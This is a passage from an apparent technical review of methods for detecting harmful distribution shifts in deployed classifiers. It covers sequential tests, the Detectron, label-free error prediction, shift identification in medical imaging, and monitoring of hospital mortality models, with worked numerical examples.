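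Averaging over the whole period since deployment can delay the alarm. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 10,000 scans, the average takes another 10,000 scans to reach 12.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a separate test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ observations before a false alarm. At 1,000 scans a day, a guaranteed average of 30 days requires δ to be 1/30,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that another method has a shorter expected delay when the increase in loss is larger.

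In tests on MNIST digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas tolerated a rise of up to 10 percentage points in the misclassification rate. Of the corruptions they tried, only moving the digit to one side was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. They also tested a CIFAR-10 model that gives a set of possible labels for each photograph. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently caused the set to omit the correct label too often, and fog did less harm when the model gave larger sets. Whether a shift is harmful can therefore depend on what the model has to output.

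An unseen disease counts as an error once someone labels it correctly, but a rare one may never trigger the alarm. If it appears in 1% of scans, it adds at most one percentage point to the error rate, well within a tolerance of five points. The hospital could monitor a loss that gives more weight to missed diseases, or track them separately.

### Models trained to disagree

Labels for new inputs often arrive late or not at all, so a drop in accuracy may have to be detected without them. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, a method that trains another classifier *g* to match the correct labels on the training data but to disagree with the deployed classifier *f* on a small batch of new inputs. If *g* can do both, the training data allow more than one answer for those inputs, so *f*'s answers are less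 trustworthy.

For each new input, training minimises

$$\ell_{\text{disagree}} = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\ne f(x)}\log g_c(x)$$

where *N* is the number of classes and $g_c$ the probability that *g* gives to class *c*. With three classes, suppose *f* chooses class A. If *g* gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is 2.30. If it gives them 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the loss is 0.80. Each of the *m* new inputs has a weight of 1/(*m* + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one training example right.

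The Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the inputs where the previous ones still agreed with *f*. It then compares the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree with *f* to the shares from 100 runs on ordinary held-out data. A variant compares the uncertainty of the classifiers' combined predictions instead. The table shows how often this variant and two simpler tests detected shifts at a false alarm rate of 5%. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, and Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals.

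| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Variant of the Mahalanobis distance | 5% | 4% | 16% | 89% |
| Detectron | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the distance detected the shift no better than random alarms would, although accuracy was significantly lower on those images. A distance can therefore miss a harmful shift as well as flag a harmless one. All three datasets in the Detectron's main experiments, including one of heart patients' records, involved harmful shifts. Its 5% false alarm rate applies to data with no shift, so these results don't show how often it would raise an alarm over a harmless change such as a new scanner.

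Ginsberg and colleagues also assume that *p*(*y*|*x*) stays fixed, and their main experiments include no unseen classes. The method would probably detect an unseen disease if its activations were far from those of the training data, because *g* could relabel those scans without changing its other predictions. It would probably miss a disease whose activations coincide with those of healthy scans, because *g* can't relabel one group without also relabeling the other.

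More recent methods are designed to ignore shifts that do not lower accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces D3M, which needs no training data during monitoring. Under certain assumptions about how the distribution changes, D3M provably detects a loss of performance from a finite sample.

### Estimating errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. These predictions are often inaccurate, so the method uses them only to separate likely large errors from the rest. It searches labelled data for a threshold that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of flagged inputs that are wrongly flagged below a set limit, such as 20%. After deployment, it tracks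 how many inputs have a predicted error above the threshold.

Suppose the classifier made large errors on 100 of 1,000 labelled scans, and the second model flagged 90 scans, 72 correctly and 18 wrongly. After deployment, the second model flags 200 of every 1,000 scans. The method assumes that at most 18 of these flags are wrong, as before, so at least 182 scans have large errors. This is far more than the original 72, so the method raises an alarm once it has enough scans to rule out chance.

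The method's protection against false alarms depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged inputs do not become more common. Suppose the new scanner only makes easy scans look difficult, and the second model wrongly flags 120 scans instead of 18. With the usual 72 correct flags, the total is 192, and the method would give a lower bound of 174 large errors when there are still only 100. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

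They compared their method with simply averaging the predicted errors, using thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets of records such as house prices and credit applications. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false, compared with 67% and 41% for the average. However, these results are not strictly comparable, because each method had its own definition of harm, based on what it would have detected with true labels. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 counted as harmful under the definition for their method and 1,218 under the definition for the average.

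They also trained models to predict income using US census data from one state, then used them in other states and years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

The guarantee limits how often the monitor raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a real drop in accuracy. If a disease absent from the training data left the chest looking healthy, the second model would probably predict a low error, because it learned from the classifier's mistakes on known diseases. The main experiments do not test this case.

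A small number of true labels can correct such predictions. If the second model predicts an error rate of 6% on all new scans, but the true rate in a labeled random sample is 3 points higher than the model predicted for that sample, the corrected estimate is 9%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on this kind of correction and reports faster, more accurate monitoring than methods that rely only on labels or only on predictions. According to the paper, methods that use no labels need assumptions about the model's calibration to guarantee a false alarm rate.

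Other monitors try to identify what caused an alarm. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild covariate shifts and runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. If both monitors raise an alarm, it diagnoses an extreme covariate shift. If the inputs seem unchanged, it attributes the alarm to a change in *p*(*y*|*x*), which only labels can reveal. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises WATCH, D3M and the method of Amoukou and colleagues for offering no protocol for what the operator should do after detection.

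### Identifying the shift in medical images

The right response depends on the type of shift. If pneumonia becomes more common, recalibrating the classifier's probabilities may be enough. A new scanner may require adjusting the images or retraining the network. If the new scanner causes the classifier to report pneumonia more often, recalibrating as though the disease had become more common could make its answers worse.

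Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, distinguish prevalence shifts (changes in how common each class is), covariate shifts and mixtures of the two. They compare the classifier's outputs with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and the features from a separate encoder with the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar\kappa_{\text{old}} + \bar\kappa_{\text{new}} - 2\,\bar\kappa_{\text{between}}$$

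where each $\bar\kappa$ is the average similarity between pairs of images, taken within the old group, within the new group or between the two. If it is 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. If all three averages are equal, it is zero.

When either kind of test finds a shift, the method estimates the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs and resamples the old images to match it. If the features no longer differ, it diagnoses a prevalence shift. If they still do, there must be a covariate shift. In that case, a difference in outputs that disappears after resampling indicates a mixture. (The paper's definition of prevalence shift holds *p*(*y*|*x*) fixed, but resampling works only if *p*(*x*|*y*) is fixed.)

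Tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs showed that monitoring needs to compare both the model's outputs and encoder features. Comparing outputs was better at detecting changes in prevalence, but on chest X-rays it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. With 250 mammogram exams, it detected 25% of scanner changes, while comparing features from trained encoders detected at least 80%.

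Detection also depended on how the encoder was trained. Features from the disease classifier were poor at detecting changes in patients' sex, while encoders trained without labels detected 85% of these changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The argument from invariance predicts this result for a nuisance variable such as sex.

With 500 images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts. It identified 89% of scanner shifts with the same number of images, or 250 exams for the mammograms, and 85% of mixtures with 1,000 images. These tests used resampled public datasets and included no unseen diseases. The method would have to classify a new disease as a change in prevalence, a covariate shift or both. It also doesn't measure whether accuracy has fallen.

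Roschewitz and colleagues use a classifier's outputs together with image features from the last layer of a different network. The outputs and features react to different shifts, so the method comes close to using layer depth to choose a response. However, the contrast depends more on training than on depth, and the study does not compare early and late layers of the same classifier.

Monitoring is harder when a model was validated on a mixed group of patients. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, describe how a model validated on varied patients and scanners may later serve mainly one subgroup. Every new image then resembles some of the validation images, but the accuracy measured during validation may no longer apply. Counting patients by subgroup would reveal the change only if the hospital records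 the relevant attribute, which it often does not.

### Monitoring hospital records

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated deployment using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Each day, the model used laboratory tests and other data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor applied the maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs, including over a moving window of 14 days.

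It detected shifts when the age of patients or the source of admissions changed, and when one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests. Switching to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, did not cause a detectable shift. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data also revealed no shift, but the moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A long window can therefore hide a brief change, even though larger samples make lasting changes easier to detect.

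The monitor checks for any change in the outputs. Subasri and colleagues used the recorded deaths to find out which changes were harmful, and the result depended on the patients' age and the measure. When they moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but average precision fell by 0.26.

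They also tested retraining the model whenever the monitor detected a shift, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in recording outcomes. Unlike the monitor, retraining needed labels. They report that this raised AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with a model that was never updated. That figure needs caution. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to chance, whereas the paper's own results for common groups of diagnoses range from 0.75 to 0.87.
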